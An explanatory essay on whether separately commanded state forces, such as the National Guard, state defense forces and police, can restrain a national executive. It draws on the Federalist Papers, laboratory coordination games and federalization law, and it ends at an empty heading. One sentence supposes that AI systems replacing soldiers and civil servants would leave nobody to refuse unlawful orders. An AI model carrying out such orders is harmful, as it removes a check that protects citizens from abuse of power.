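# Federalism and separately controlled armed forces as a check on national executives

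## What is the check, and who commands which armed forces?

Federalism is a constitutional division of power between a national government and regional governments that it did not create and cannot simply dismiss. The United States, Germany, India and Brazil are all federations. Their regional governments are elected separately and run their own police, and the American states also have soldiers. Constitutional writers have long hoped that this arrangement would restrain a national executive, meaning a president or prime minister together with the departments, police and armed forces under their command. Such restraint would matter most when the people who work for the executive do nothing to restrain it.

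Suppose an American president orders federal officers to arrest the organizers of a lawful protest and hold them without charge. A judge rules the order unlawful, but the president ignores the ruling. Every federal officer obeys the president, including the generals, the prosecutors, and the marshals who should enforce the ruling. But the state's governor forbids the state police to help with the arrests, refuses to lend the state's jails, and sends the state's own soldiers to guard the next march. Every check inside the national government has failed, and only the governor and the people who take the governor's orders might still hold the president back.

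Former officials have rehearsed milder versions of this case. *Stress-Testing State Power* (2024) describes two exercises that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, ran in May 2024 with former agency heads, general counsels and senior National Guard officers. In one, a Republican governor of Texas and a Democratic president clashed over the use of the Guard at a protest. The organizers asked the players to weigh constitutional, legal and policy factors, so both sides still cared what the law was. The case above does not assume that the president cares.

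American lawyers have explained the states' role in several ways, few of which have much to do with force. Just Security's *Introduction to "Fight Back"*, which opens a series of essays on how states can oppose the second Trump administration, describes three. The oldest view treated the states and the national government as separate sovereigns, each supreme in its own sphere. That view was obsolete by the 1930s, when the New Deal built a large federal regulatory state. Herbert Wechsler, a law professor at Columbia, argued that national politics protects the states, because they help to choose senators, House members and the president, which gives national politicians reason to leave them alone. More recently, Heather Gerken of Yale and others have stressed how far the national government depends on the states to run shared programs such as Medicaid.

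The essay is openly hostile to the administration, but its doubts about Wechsler's theory hold under any president, because members of Congress now tend to vote with their party more than with their state. Gerken's account is also limited, because mutual dependence protects the states only while the president wants the shared programs to work. In the opening case, the president has stopped listening to anyone in Washington, and the remaining check is that governors command their own armed people.

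### The forces and their commanders

The president commands the active-duty military, and Congress sets its maximum size each year. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a briefing on the annual defense bill, reports that the president has asked for 40,100 more active troops in fiscal 2027 than Congress authorized for 2026. The services sometimes miss their authorized numbers.

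The United States has no single national police force. *Federal Law Enforcement Officers, 2023* (Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison, 2026) covers officers at 88 federal agencies who may make arrests, carry firearms or both. About half of them worked for the Department of Homeland Security, including 46,047 at Customs and Border Protection and 12,318 at Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Immigration enforcement has grown since 2025, so the present total is probably higher.

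The National Guard consists of part-time military units that serve under a state's governor unless the president lawfully calls them into federal service. It is a serious fighting force. The Air National Guard puts the whole Guard at 20 percent of the American military for 4 percent of the defense budget. Army and Air Force units make up the Guard, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) briefing on the reserves gives their authorized strength for 2026 as 328,000 and 106,300. (The other reserves, some 330,600 people, belong to the national government alone.)

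Who commands a Guard unit on a given day depends on its duty status:

- In state active duty, the governor commands and the state pays.
- Under Title 32 of the U.S. Code, the collection of federal statutes, the governor still commands but the national government pays.
- Under Title 10, the national government both commands and pays, and the members are federal troops.

Major General Gregory Knight (2026), head of the Vermont National Guard, gave state legislators this same outline in January 2026 but called it a vast oversimplification, because the statuses come in nearly 30 variants. The transfer from a governor's command to the president's is called federalization, and several statutes allow it, some without the governor's consent. The legislators had been asking Knight how a Vermont unit, the 158th Fighter Wing, had come to leave on a federal deployment. The governor had no say in the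 deployment, which relied on a statute that lets the president mobilize reserve forces for up to 24 months during a declared national emergency, in this case one about drug trafficking.

A state defense force is a volunteer military body that belongs to one state alone. The U.S. Code's *Title 32—National Guard* provides that such a force "may not be called, ordered, or drafted into the armed forces", though membership does not exempt anyone from being called to serve individually. The same provision bars members of the reserves, including the National Guard, from joining, so a governor cannot shield Guard soldiers from federalization by enrolling them in the state defense force.

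These forces are small, and nobody seems to keep a current national count. The last official membership total, in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Department of Defense Interaction with State Defense Forces* (2014), uses data from 2005. Federico (2026), in *State Defense Forces & Disaster Preparedness*, found active forces in 20 states and Puerto Rico. Florida had about 1,000 members, Virginia 200 and Indiana 70. Federico wrote for the American Legislative Exchange Council, an association of state legislators that wants more states to create such forces, so these numbers are unlikely to be too low. Most states do not pay members for training, and members need not train for combat. Florida's volunteers searched for survivors after hurricanes, Virginia's delivered chainsaws in a winter storm, and Indiana's help run the Guard's shooting ranges. The forces were much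 larger in October 1941, when war was approaching and they had 108,765 members.

Police are the largest armed body outside the president's command and the most scattered. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (2022) counted 17,541 agencies. Governors command the state police, voters in most counties elect a sheriff, and city police chiefs usually answer to a mayor or council. Local police departments employed 59 percent of sworn officers (those with the power of arrest) and sheriffs' offices employed 24 percent. State police and specialized agencies together employed the rest, about one officer in six. A governor who wants the police to resist a president can give direct orders to only a small part of them and has to persuade the rest.

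The newest police total, in the FBI's *Officers Killed and Assaulted in the Line of Duty, 2025* (2026), may include some federal officers, because federal agencies also contribute to the report. The total is close to a Bureau of Justice Statistics count that excludes federal officers. The Bureau counted about 708,000 sworn officers in general-purpose state and local agencies at the end of 2020, a figure reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Local Police Departments in the US*.

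| Force | Who commands it | Who pays | Latest official strength | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active-duty military | President | National government | 1,302,800 authorized, fiscal 2026, without the Coast Guard | Congressional Research Service |
| Federal police agencies | President, through department heads, for most officers | National government | 133,798 full-time officers, fiscal 2023 | Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison |
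| National Guard | Governor; president after federalization | Mostly the national government; the state during state active duty | 434,300 authorized, fiscal 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
| State defense forces | Governor | State | About 14,000, on 2005 data | Department of Defense Inspector General |
| State, county and city police | Governor, sheriff, or mayor and council | State, county or city | 751,989 full-time officers, October 2025 | FBI |

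The table does not predict who would win a fight, because police carry sidearms while the Army has tanks, and many active-duty troops are overseas or at sea. The governors also do not act together, and the Guard averages about 8,000 people per jurisdiction across the fifty states, three territories and the District of Columbia.

The president can also federalize the Guard, which moves it from the governors' command to the president's. While governors command it, about 1.2 million armed people serve outside the president's command, compared with some 1.4 million active troops and federal police under it. If a president federalized the entire Guard, fewer than 800,000 would remain outside, nearly all of them police, and the president would command almost 1.9 million.

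### Two kinds of safeguard

Many familiar checks on a president are cooperation-dependent safeguards, which work only if people under the president's own command refuse unlawful orders. A federal court can rule against the president, but the marshals who enforce its judgments belong to the Department of Justice. Congress can impeach and remove a president, but someone has to enforce the removal. Neither branch has much force of its own. In Lopez-Jauffret and Goodison's count, the Capitol Police had 2,055 officers and the Supreme Court's police had 177, while executive branch agencies employed 91 percent of all federal officers. If AI systems took over the work of the soldiers, agents and civil servants these checks depend on, there might be nobody left to refuse unlawful orders.

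A self-enforcing safeguard holds regardless of what the executive's subordinates do, because other actors have both the means and a reason to resist. The obvious candidate for such an actor is a governor with a separate police force, budget and electorate.

A state trooper can refuse the governor just as a marine can refuse the president, and a governor whose troopers refuse cannot obstruct anyone. But the state chooses, pays and commands its troopers, so the president cannot dismiss them, promote more pliable ones or stop their wages. A president who had won over or purged the whole federal service would still face fifty governors with mandates of their own, and thousands of sheriffs and police chiefs whom no governor can simply place under the president's control.

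That independence equally protects a governor who is in the wrong. Just Security concedes that for many Americans "states' rights" still brings to mind the officials who defended racial segregation. The opening case assumes that the president is the one breaking the law, but in a real dispute both sides would claim to be acting lawfully.

### Four conditions

To restrain a national executive, regional forces need separate command, enough capacity to matter, protection against takeover by the central government, and willingness to resist. A force that lacks any one of these is a weak check.

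Separate command means that the national executive neither appoints nor can dismiss the person giving the orders. A National Guard unit meets both conditions in state active duty and under Title 32, but the same unit meets neither under Title 10.

The capacity a governor needs depends on the goal. Closing the state's jails to federal prisoners takes almost none, while standing between federal agents and a crowd for a month takes thousands of trained people with vehicles and radios, which Indiana's 70 volunteers could not attempt. Most governors would need to make an unlawful policy slow, difficult, and hard to carry out unseen, rather than defeat the national government. Much of their capacity depends on decisions in Washington. Federico writes that Congress and the National Guard Bureau, the federal office that oversees the Guard, set each state's share of Guard members according to federal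 needs. Florida has had just over 12,000 members since 1958, though its population has more than quadrupled.

A national government can take control of state forces through law, money or people. Federalization is the clearest legal route. The U.S. Code also lets the president cut off federal money and other aid to a state's Guard if the state does not meet federal requirements for it. The state cannot respond by raising a different army, because in peacetime it may keep no troops except its Guard and a defense force, and the defense force needs Congress's permission. Congress withdrew that permission in 1947 and, except for two years during the Korean War, did not restore it until 1955. Police are less exposed to federal takeover, since the Code leaves states free to maintain them. But many police officers also serve in the Guard, as Federico points out, so a president who federalizes a state's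 Guard also takes some of its police.

Judged by the two middle conditions together, each force available to the American states has a drawback. The National Guard has weapons and training, but the president can take control of it. The president cannot call up state defense forces as units, but they are tiny and mostly do disaster relief. The police are numerous and hard for the president to take over, but they are not soldiers and most of them do not work for the governor.

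The check also depends on willingness, which personnel counts don't measure. A governor from the president's party may approve of the unlawful order, or may fear the party's voters more than the courts. A governor who objects still has to find troopers and soldiers willing to stand in front of armed federal agents, some of whom they may have trained or served with.

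## Why might divided command restrain a national executive?

The hope that state governments would resist the national one is as old as the Constitution. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays, in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. Opponents objected that the new government could keep an army in peacetime, so Hamilton and Madison had to explain what would happen if the people in charge of it turned it against the country.

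Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 28* (1787) that citizens can resist rulers who betray them more easily in a federation than in a country with only one government. Under a single government, towns and districts have no governments of their own to organize a defense, so citizens must take up arms "without concert, without system, without resource". The usurpers hold the offices and the army, and can put down each rising before it spreads. In a federation, state legislatures are already organized and can spot a plot sooner than private citizens can, draw on their states' money and men, and agree on a plan together. Distance also helps, because an army that subdues one state must leave it to fight the others, and the beaten state can then rise again.

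Hamilton expected the rivalry to work in both directions, with the national government also checking states that abused their citizens. His argument depended on citizens who "understand their rights and are disposed to defend them". He still called it an axiom that the states would give complete security against national usurpation "in all possible contingencies", which is far more than the argument supports.

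In *The Federalist 46* (1788), Madison described how a state could resist an unpopular federal measure without fighting. Its people might refuse to cooperate with federal officers, its governor would show disapproval, and its legislature would put obstacles in the way. A large state could cause serious trouble this way, and several neighboring states could present obstructions that the national government "would hardly be willing to encounter". Madison thought that only a general attack on the states' authority would unite them all. He expected that they would then plan a common defense and fight if they had to, as the colonies had fought Britain.

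### Madison's arithmetic

To show that the states would win such a fight, Madison assumed that the national government had the largest regular army the country could support, and that this army was entirely devoted to it. This is close to the opening case, in which every federal soldier obeys. The best estimates of the day put the largest army a country could keep at one soldier for every hundred inhabitants, or one for every 25 people able to bear arms. For the United States, that meant at most 25,000 or 30,000 troops. They would face a militia of nearly half a million ordinary citizens whom the states could call to arms.

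The same sum with the latest official strengths comes out very differently.

| Comparison | Outside the national executive's command | Under its command | People outside for each person under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison's estimate, 1788 | Nearly 500,000 | 25,000 to 30,000 | About 17 to 20 |
| National Guard against the active-duty military | 434,300 | 1,302,800 | 0.33 |
| Guard, state defense forces and state and local police against the active-duty military and federal police | About 1,200,000 | About 1,437,000 | 0.84 |
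| The same forces after a president federalizes the whole Guard | About 766,000 | About 1,871,000 | 0.41 |

Adding the national government's own reservists would lower the 0.84 to 0.68.

The balance has changed because the states' forces have shrunk. The regular army is still well below Madison's maximum of one soldier per hundred people, which would allow 3.4 million active troops in a country of some 340 million. The United States has well under half that. By Madison's figures, the militia was at least a sixth of the population, while the Guard includes roughly one American in 800. The Guard is smaller than the militia of 1788 even in absolute numbers, though the country has roughly 90 times as many people. Madison was counting armed citizens, and the nearest modern equivalent would be private gun owners, but they have no state-appointed officers and many would presumably side with the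 president.

Headcount is now a poor measure of military strength, though it was a reasonable first estimate when militiamen and regular soldiers carried similar weapons. More than six in ten of the 1.2 million people outside the president's command are police officers, who have no effective weapons against armored vehicles or aircraft. The Guard has both but trains mostly part-time. Its units also get much of their ammunition, spare parts and satellite links through the national military, so a governor might lose the use of a fighter wing within weeks even if the whole wing stayed loyal.

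Hamilton's point about distance holds up better today. If a president divided all the active troops and federal police evenly among the states, each state would get fewer than 29,000, with nobody left for duties abroad. That could be enough to win a battle in any one state but not to govern all fifty against their will. So the non-violent resistance that Madison described first, and more briefly, is now the more plausible part of the argument.

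### Whose militia was it?

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed ratification, thought the state militias would be no real safeguard. According to the University of Louisville, they warned that Congress's powers to raise armies and to regulate and discipline the militias would guarantee standing armies and tyranny. If the national government organizes, arms and can summon the militia, the states have no separate force with which to resist it.

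In *The Federalist 29* (1788), Hamilton answered critics who feared that Congress would form "select corps" of eager young men loyal to itself, or would march one state's militia hundreds of miles to crush the citizens of another. Hamilton wanted a select corps. He argued that training the whole population would take too much labor, while a smaller body, nearly as good as regular soldiers, would reduce the need for an army and could stand up to one if it existed. He replied to the fear of distant marches that a tyrant with an army would not need the militia, and that if he had no army, militiamen angry at being sent far from home to oppress their countrymen might well turn on him instead.

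Hamilton's main reply to the Anti-Federalists was that the states would appoint the militia's officers, which would "always secure to them a preponderating influence". Madison relied on the same provision. But the Constitution gives the national government authority over any part of the militia in its service, whoever appointed the officers. Hamilton's safeguard looks self-enforcing, but after a lawful call-up the state's influence lasts only as long as those officers are willing to disobey the president. On this point the Anti-Federalists had the stronger argument, at least for any force that the president can call up.

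### Why resistance depends on expectations

Both founders also assumed that the states would act together. Madison pictured one set of representatives contending against thirteen, with the whole people supporting the thirteen. Modern theorists try to explain that unity rather than assume it.

Barry Weingast, in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), modeled policing rulers as a coordination problem, in which people can stop a ruler only if enough of them act at once. Limits on power last when officials find it in their interest to respect them, which depends on what they expect the public to do. Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui, in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012), assigned numerical payoffs to a version of Weingast's game so that people could play it in a laboratory. The players were a leader and two "responders",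 roles that a president and two states, A and B, fit well.

The president moves first and can respect both states, attack both, or attack one and share the proceeds with the other. The states then decide simultaneously whether to resist. A state that resists loses one point whether or not the resistance succeeds, and it succeeds only if both states resist. Each cell gives the payoffs to the president, state A and state B, in that order.

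| President's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect both | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Attack both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Attack A, reward B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the president attacks both states and B resists, A gets 7 by resisting too and 2 by staying quiet. If B stays quiet, A gets 1 by resisting and 2 by staying quiet. If *q* is the chance that B resists, resisting gives A an average of 7*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 6*q*, which exceeds 2 only when *q* is above one in six. The president gets 12 from an attack that works, 0 if both states resist, and a certain 6 from leaving them alone, so attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of joint resistance is below one half. Two states with the same forces and the same grievances can therefore deter a president or fail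 to, depending on what each expects of the other.

The president does better by attacking A and rewarding B. State B then gets 9 by staying quiet, 8 by resisting alone and 7 by helping A to win, so it has no selfish reason to resist. A can see this and gives in. The president gets 8, compared with 6 for respecting both states. If everyone is selfish and the game lasts one round, a president who respects both states always passes up a gain.

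Weingast's solution is to have the game repeat. Suppose each state resists every attack, including attacks on the other, as long as the other has always done the same. If either state ever fails to resist, cooperation ends and the president attacks both from then on. A state that takes the reward gets 9 now and 2 in every later round, while a state that helps its neighbor gets 7 now and 8 in every later round. Helping therefore means giving up 2 points now to gain 6 in each later round. With these payoffs, helping is worthwhile if a state values the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one, which is not a demanding condition.

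Cason and Mui noticed that repetition also helps the president. If a rewarded state resists, the president can make an example of it by attacking it next. National executives can single out one state in practice. *Agonistic Federalism*, a 2026 article in the *Texas Law Review*, recounts how the Department of Agriculture stopped money for Maine's child nutrition programs after the state let two transgender children compete in a sporting event. The administration demanded an apology from the governor before it would restore the money. Such treatment could discourage other governors from resisting.

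In Cason and Mui's experiment, leaders readily used this kind of punishment. The 378 subjects came from two universities and mostly played for US$25 to $40 or a similar sum in Australian dollars. The researchers compared them with 144 subjects from an earlier experiment. In one set of eight-round games, there were nine cases in which the leader attacked in the first round, only the rewarded player resisted, and attacks continued for most of the game. The leader punished that player in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled the responders' labels each round so that leaders could not tell whom to punish, rewarded players resisted 30.2 percent of the time, up from 12.8 percent.

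They also let some pairs send each other a nonbinding private message before acting, stating only whether the sender meant to resist. The table shows how often leaders attacked after players had 20 rounds to learn the game.

| Who played together | No messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% |
| Same group for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% |
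| Same group until a die roll ended the game, after 8 rounds on average | 87.9% | 53.2% |

Repetition alone helped less than one would expect from Weingast's argument, and only the 50-round groups showed a clear statistical drop. Messages helped more consistently, and the rewarded player's message mattered most. The pair resisted together 48 to 70 percent of the time when both players promised to resist, but at most 4 percent of the time when the rewarded player made no such promise. Richer conversation may help further. Cason and Mui found in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015) that joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent when players could write freely.

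Secrecy seems to matter too. *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007) reports an earlier experiment in which leaders who could read players' messages used them to choose whom to attack. Governors might have trouble planning in secret, since a national government has intelligence agencies.

The participants played for small sums, with one partner each, against a leader who could not arrest them, so the size of the effects probably does not carry over to governors. The direction might, and it fits Hamilton's belief that state legislatures would be useful because they could communicate. It also matters a little that governments are groups. When Cason and Mui replaced each player with a group, resistance and attacks occurred at the same rates as among individuals.

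### State governments as a signal

In the game, everyone knows when the president has attacked, but in practice people disagree about whether a deployment or an arrest is lawful, and someone who would resist a clear violation may not resist a doubtful one. De Figueiredo and Weingast, in *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005), argued that a constitution can help by acting as a focal point, a solution that people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. If the constitution forbids an act by the national government, the states can treat that act as the trigger for resistance without negotiating each time.

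A state government can help its citizens coordinate, as the constitution helps the states coordinate. Suppose a million people in one state believe a federal order is unlawful. Each can refuse to help but doesn't know whether others will, and a person who refuses alone may lose a job or go to jail. When the governor publicly orders the state police to withhold help, everyone learns of it at once and knows that everyone else has too. They also learn what to do, from an official they already recognize. If other governors issue similar orders the same day, people in those states can also see that they are not alone. In the terms of the game, this raises *q* for all of them, perhaps enough to make resistance worth the risk.

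A governor's order is a weaker signal to citizens when the law is unclear. *Agonistic Federalism* identifies several uncertainties in the constitutional rules between Washington and the states, and a president's lawyers can usually cite a statute in support of the president's position. The order is also less informative if people expected it anyway. For example, if a governor denounces everything the president does, citizens have little reason to think that this time is different.

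Stronger states would make resistance more credible, but they could also leave the national government too weak. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast, 2007) describes two dangers that are hard to avoid together: a center strong enough to overawe the regions, and one too weak to stop them from leaving shared burdens to others. The tension is sharper when states control armed forces, because a state that can stop a president from acting unlawfully can also defy a lawful president or start a civil war.

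### Checks that back each other up

The political scientist Jenna Bednar argues in *The Safeguards of Federalism* (2012) that retaliation between governments, the natural sanction in any federation, is so damaging that it does little to prevent minor violations. This also limits what states can do, because a president who takes authority in small steps might never take one that is worth a confrontation.

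Bednar's answer is to consider all the checks together. *Coverage* (2012), another chapter of Bednar's book on federal design, describes structural, political, judicial and popular safeguards. Each has its own weaknesses, but the chapter argues that one can stand in where another fails. For example, a court can deal with an overreach too small for governors to fight over, and voters can punish one that no court will hear. *The Robust Federation*, the full book, holds that no safeguard is sufficient alone but that together they can protect the boundaries between governments. Adding more safeguards is only part of the solution, because each must also react at the right point. Bednar notes that the people who operate them often have purposes of their own, so they may act at the wrong time. A governor running for president might call out the Guard too early, and one who wants a federal disaster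 grant might do so too late.

This is more reassuring about ordinary politics than about the opening case, where the marshals do not enforce the court's ruling and the president ignores Congress. The states have then lost most of their backup and must rely on the safeguard that is most damaging to use. The ruling would still have some use even if no marshal acted on it, because fifty governors and several hundred thousand police officers would know that a judge thinks the president has exceeded the legal limits on the office.

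James Gardner, writing in the federalism journal *Publius*, reaches a more modest conclusion than Hamilton did. According to *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* (2026), a summary of Gardner's article, regional governments complicate and slow a national power grab but do not stop it. They make it harder to force compliance, and they keep opposition parties and civil society alive for a later recovery. To do even this, regions need powers that the center cannot easily amend away, courts willing to defend those powers, and their own money. Where regions depend on the center for funds, or the center controls their elections, they may end up carrying out its policies. Delay is still useful if an election is due before the president can finish taking power.

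### Fifty governors, or one decision fifty times?

A president would have to win over or frighten many governors, but whether their number offers safety depends on how independently they decide. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each of the 50 has an even chance of resisting an unlawful order, and that the president succeeds if fewer than ten resist.

Suppose each of the 50 governors is equally likely to resist or not, and the president succeeds if nine or fewer resist. If the governors decide independently, the president succeeds about 3 times in a million. If the 25 governors from the president's party never resist and the other 25 still decide independently, the president succeeds about 11 percent of the time. If all 50 governors decide together, so that either all of them resist or none do, the president succeeds half the time.

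| How governors decide | Average number who resist | Chance that fewer than ten resist |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 independently | 25 | About 3 in a million |
| 25 never resist, 25 decide independently | 12.5 | About 11% |
| All 50 together | 25 | 50% |

On average, 25 governors resist whether they all decide independently or all decide together, but the risk of failure is more than 150,000 times higher when they decide together. Adding states does not fix this, because a hundred governors who all decide together would also fail half the time. Even a one-in-ten chance that something holds back every governor at once, such as a threat to cut off federal money, keeps the risk of failure at 10 percent or more, however many states there are.

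Party loyalty is the most obvious common influence on governors. According to *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024), officials below the national level in federal republics owe their positions to local politics, which is why they can be expected to judge independently. But a governor who has to win a primary among the president's supporters owes the position partly to the president. *Agonistic Federalism* finds that conflict between Washington and the states since 2025 has been strongly partisan, so American conditions are closer to the case in which half the governors never resist than to the one in which all 50 decide independently.

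Partisanship can also strengthen resistance, because governors from the other party may be much more likely to resist than a coin toss implies. If each of those 25 still decides independently but resists with a probability of three-quarters, the president's chance of success drops from 11 percent to about 4 in 100,000. But governors of one party tend to share donors, advisers and polls. If all 25 make the same choice, with even odds of resisting, the president again succeeds half the time.

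Resistance from only one party is also easier for the president's supporters to dismiss. In Cason and Mui's experiment, the promise that changed people's behavior came from the player who stood to gain by staying quiet. The closest equivalent among the states is a governor of the president's own party who publicly refuses to cooperate. Troopers, judges and other governors would learn more from that refusal than from another one by the opposition.

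## How can a president take command of a state's National Guard?

A governor who resists a president can lose command of the state's best-armed force, its National Guard, in a day. On June 7, 2025, the president signed a memorandum calling at least 2,000 members of the National Guard into federal service. That evening the defense secretary sent it to the adjutant general of California, who runs the state's Guard for the governor. The adjutant general gave up command, which did not require the governor's agreement, and forwarded the papers to the governor, who objected and sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, recounts these events in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), an early ruling in the lawsuit.

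### How the militia acquired two masters

Two clauses of the Constitution divide authority over the militia. Congress may provide for calling it out to execute federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions. Congress may also provide for organizing, arming and disciplining the militia, and for governing any part of it in federal service. The states appoint the officers and train the militia according to the discipline Congress prescribes. Neither clause gives a governor the right to refuse a call.

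In 1792 Congress ordered able-bodied male citizens aged 18 to 45 to enroll in the militia and bring their own muskets. People mostly ignored this for more than a century, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990). Another 1792 law let the president call out state militias, and in 1794 George Washington used it to lead them against a tax revolt, the Whiskey Rebellion, according to SCOTUSblog. Before the president could call out a militia to enforce federal law, a federal judge had to certify that the courts could not cope. Congress dropped that requirement in 1795, in a predecessor of today's Insurrection Act.

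The 1795 act did not settle who would decide whether an emergency existed. The Supreme Court took up that question in *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a case Croner (2026) describes in *Presidential Discretion and the Insurrection Act*. A court-martial had fined Jacob Mott, a militiaman, for ignoring a call-up during the War of 1812. A deputy marshal named Martin seized Mott's mare to cover the fine, and Mott sued to get her back. Justice Joseph Story wrote for the whole court that the president alone decides whether an emergency exists, and that his decision is "conclusive upon all other persons". That phrase plainly covers governors, but lawyers still argue about whether it covers judges.

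The Dick Act of 1903 brought the militia closer to the modern Guard. It separated an organized militia, the National Guard, from the mass of men liable to serve, and provided federal money and regular Army instructors to train it. Governors got much better soldiers but came to depend on federal money for them. When Congress tried in 1908 to make the Guard available abroad, the attorney general concluded that the Militia Clauses did not allow it, since a foreign expedition was not one of their three purposes.

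Congress got around this in 1916 by using its separate power to raise armies. Guard members now swore to obey the president as well as the governor, and the president could draft them into the Army. The draft ended their membership in the militia, and the law did not provide for restoring it, so World War I nearly destroyed the Guard as an organization.

Under dual enlistment, introduced in 1933, everyone who joins a state's Guard also joins the National Guard of the United States, a federal reserve, and moves back and forth between the two. Because these soldiers are also federal reservists, a governor can no longer object that they are state militia and may serve only the three constitutional purposes.

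Governors regained some control in 1952, when Congress allowed the government to order Guard units to active duty without an emergency, but only if the governor consented. Governors routinely consented until 1985, when California's governor refused to let 450 members train in Honduras and Maine's governor refused a similar mission. Congress responded in 1986 with the Montgomery Amendment, which bars governors from blocking duty abroad because they object to its location, purpose, type or schedule.

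Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota challenged the amendment after a training mission to Central America, and the Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously. It reasoned that Guard members on federal duty have temporarily left the state militia, so the limits in the Militia Clauses do not apply to them. Congress had chosen to give governors a veto and could take the veto away. The Court added that a governor could still refuse a mission that would leave the state unable to handle a local emergency. It also noted that Minnesota had about 13,000 Guard members and that federal missions took at most a few hundred at a time. That comparison would not apply to a state whose entire Guard the president had called up, but the ruling does not depend on it.

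### Today's routes to federal command

Several statutes now let a president federalize the Guard, and a president can choose whichever best fits the facts or the politics. The table also includes Title 32 duty, which can give a president much of the same help without federalization.

| Route | Trigger | Governor's role | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 12406 | Invasion, rebellion, danger of either, or inability to execute federal law with the regular forces | Passes on the order but cannot refuse | Available, with deference on the facts |
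| Insurrection Act, state request | Insurrection against a state's government | The affected state must ask; other governors cannot refuse | Little modern law |
| Insurrection Act, judicial proceedings | Obstruction or rebellion makes ordinary enforcement through the courts impracticable | None | Probably deferential |
| Insurrection Act, denial of rights | Violence or conspiracy deprives people of constitutional rights that the state does not protect | None | Disputed |
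| Insurrection Act, obstruction | Violence or conspiracy obstructs federal law | None | Disputed |
| Title 32 | A federal mission that a governor accepts | Consents and keeps command | Mostly concerns where the troops may go |

Section 12406 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the president to issue orders "through the governors of the States". California argued that this gave its governor at least a right to be consulted. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, noting that Congress had explicitly required consent in a neighboring provision, on voluntary active duty, but not in this one. The court thought that if the president had bypassed the governor altogether, the remedy would be at most an order to send the governor the paperwork.

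In that ruling, the judges also rejected the government's claim that courts could not review the president's decision at all, even if no evidence supported it. They held that they could check whether the decision reflected "a colorable assessment of the facts and law" within a range of honest judgment. This standard is easy to meet, but a president who invents a rebellion should fail it.

The trigger that applies when a president is unable to execute federal law has since become much harder to use. In *Trump v. Illinois* in December 2025, the Supreme Court concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military. The president must therefore show both that regular soldiers could lawfully execute the law in that situation and that they would be unable to do so. Federal law usually forbids soldiers from executing the law, so Croner considers this trigger essentially unusable for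 immigration enforcement. The triggers for invasion and rebellion remain available.

The Insurrection Act is older and broader. The U.S. Code's *Title 10* (2023) sets it out in five short sections, with four grounds for using it. Only one ground depends on a request from the state, which must come from the legislature, or from the governor if the legislature cannot meet. The president may then call up other states' militias without their governors' consent.

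The judicial-proceedings trigger dates from July 1861, a few months into the Civil War. It applies whenever "the President considers" that unlawful obstructions, combinations, assemblages or rebellion make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. The act does not define these terms.

The other two triggers date from 1871, when the Ku Klux Klan was terrorizing Black citizens and their allies in the South. Under the denial-of-rights trigger, the president must act if violence or conspiracy deprives any group of its constitutional rights and the state authorities "are unable, fail, or refuse" to protect those rights. Requiring the governor's consent would make little sense, since the governor may be one of the officials failing to protect them.

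The obstruction trigger covers any insurrection, domestic violence, unlawful combination or conspiracy that "opposes or obstructs the execution of the laws of the United States". Read literally, that includes three people agreeing to chain shut the doors of a federal office. The president may respond with the militia, the armed forces or "any other means".

Whichever trigger the president uses, he or she must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to go home within a limited time. One such proclamation, in June 1963, was addressed to the governor of Alabama, among others. The act requires no vote in Congress and sets no end date. From October 2006 it also covered natural disasters and terrorist attacks, but the president had to notify Congress. Congress repealed both the expansion and the notification requirement in January 2008.

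A president can also take command without alleging disorder. The emergency mobilization that sent Vermont's fighter wing abroad removed it from the governor's control as completely as a call-up for domestic unrest would have. A governor loses the use of Guard troops at home whether the president sends them to a protest or to the Caribbean.

### Willing governors and the District of Columbia

Under Title 32, the president has to ask the governor for the use of a state's National Guard. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *National Guard Mobilization* (2026), a briefing for that state's legislators, lists training, military schools, marksmanship competitions and homeland defense among the uses of Title 32 status. Section 502(f) also covers missions that the president or the defense secretary requests, which the governor can decline.

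A president facing a hostile governor might therefore ask friendly governors for troops. Protect Democracy's *Understanding the National Guard* explains that a state cannot lawfully send its Guard under Title 32 into another state that objects. But the president can send federalized units anywhere, as he did when he sent Texas soldiers to Illinois in 2025. Hamilton expected militiamen to resent being sent into another state for this purpose, but today the president can pick units from states where they are less likely to resent it.

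The District of Columbia has no governor, and the president commands its Guard at all times. In June 2020, thousands of Guard members deployed in Washington in response to the Black Lives Matter protests. Mirasola (2023) concludes from the available evidence that President Trump relied on a claimed constitutional power that needs no statute. Mirasola also recounts that the commander of the District's Guard considered relying on a different theory of inherent power to retake the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The check from separate command is therefore weakest in the capital, where a president's seizure of power would probably begin. The nearest independently commanded soldiers belong to Maryland and Virginia, whose governors have no authority in the District.

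### When may soldiers act as police?

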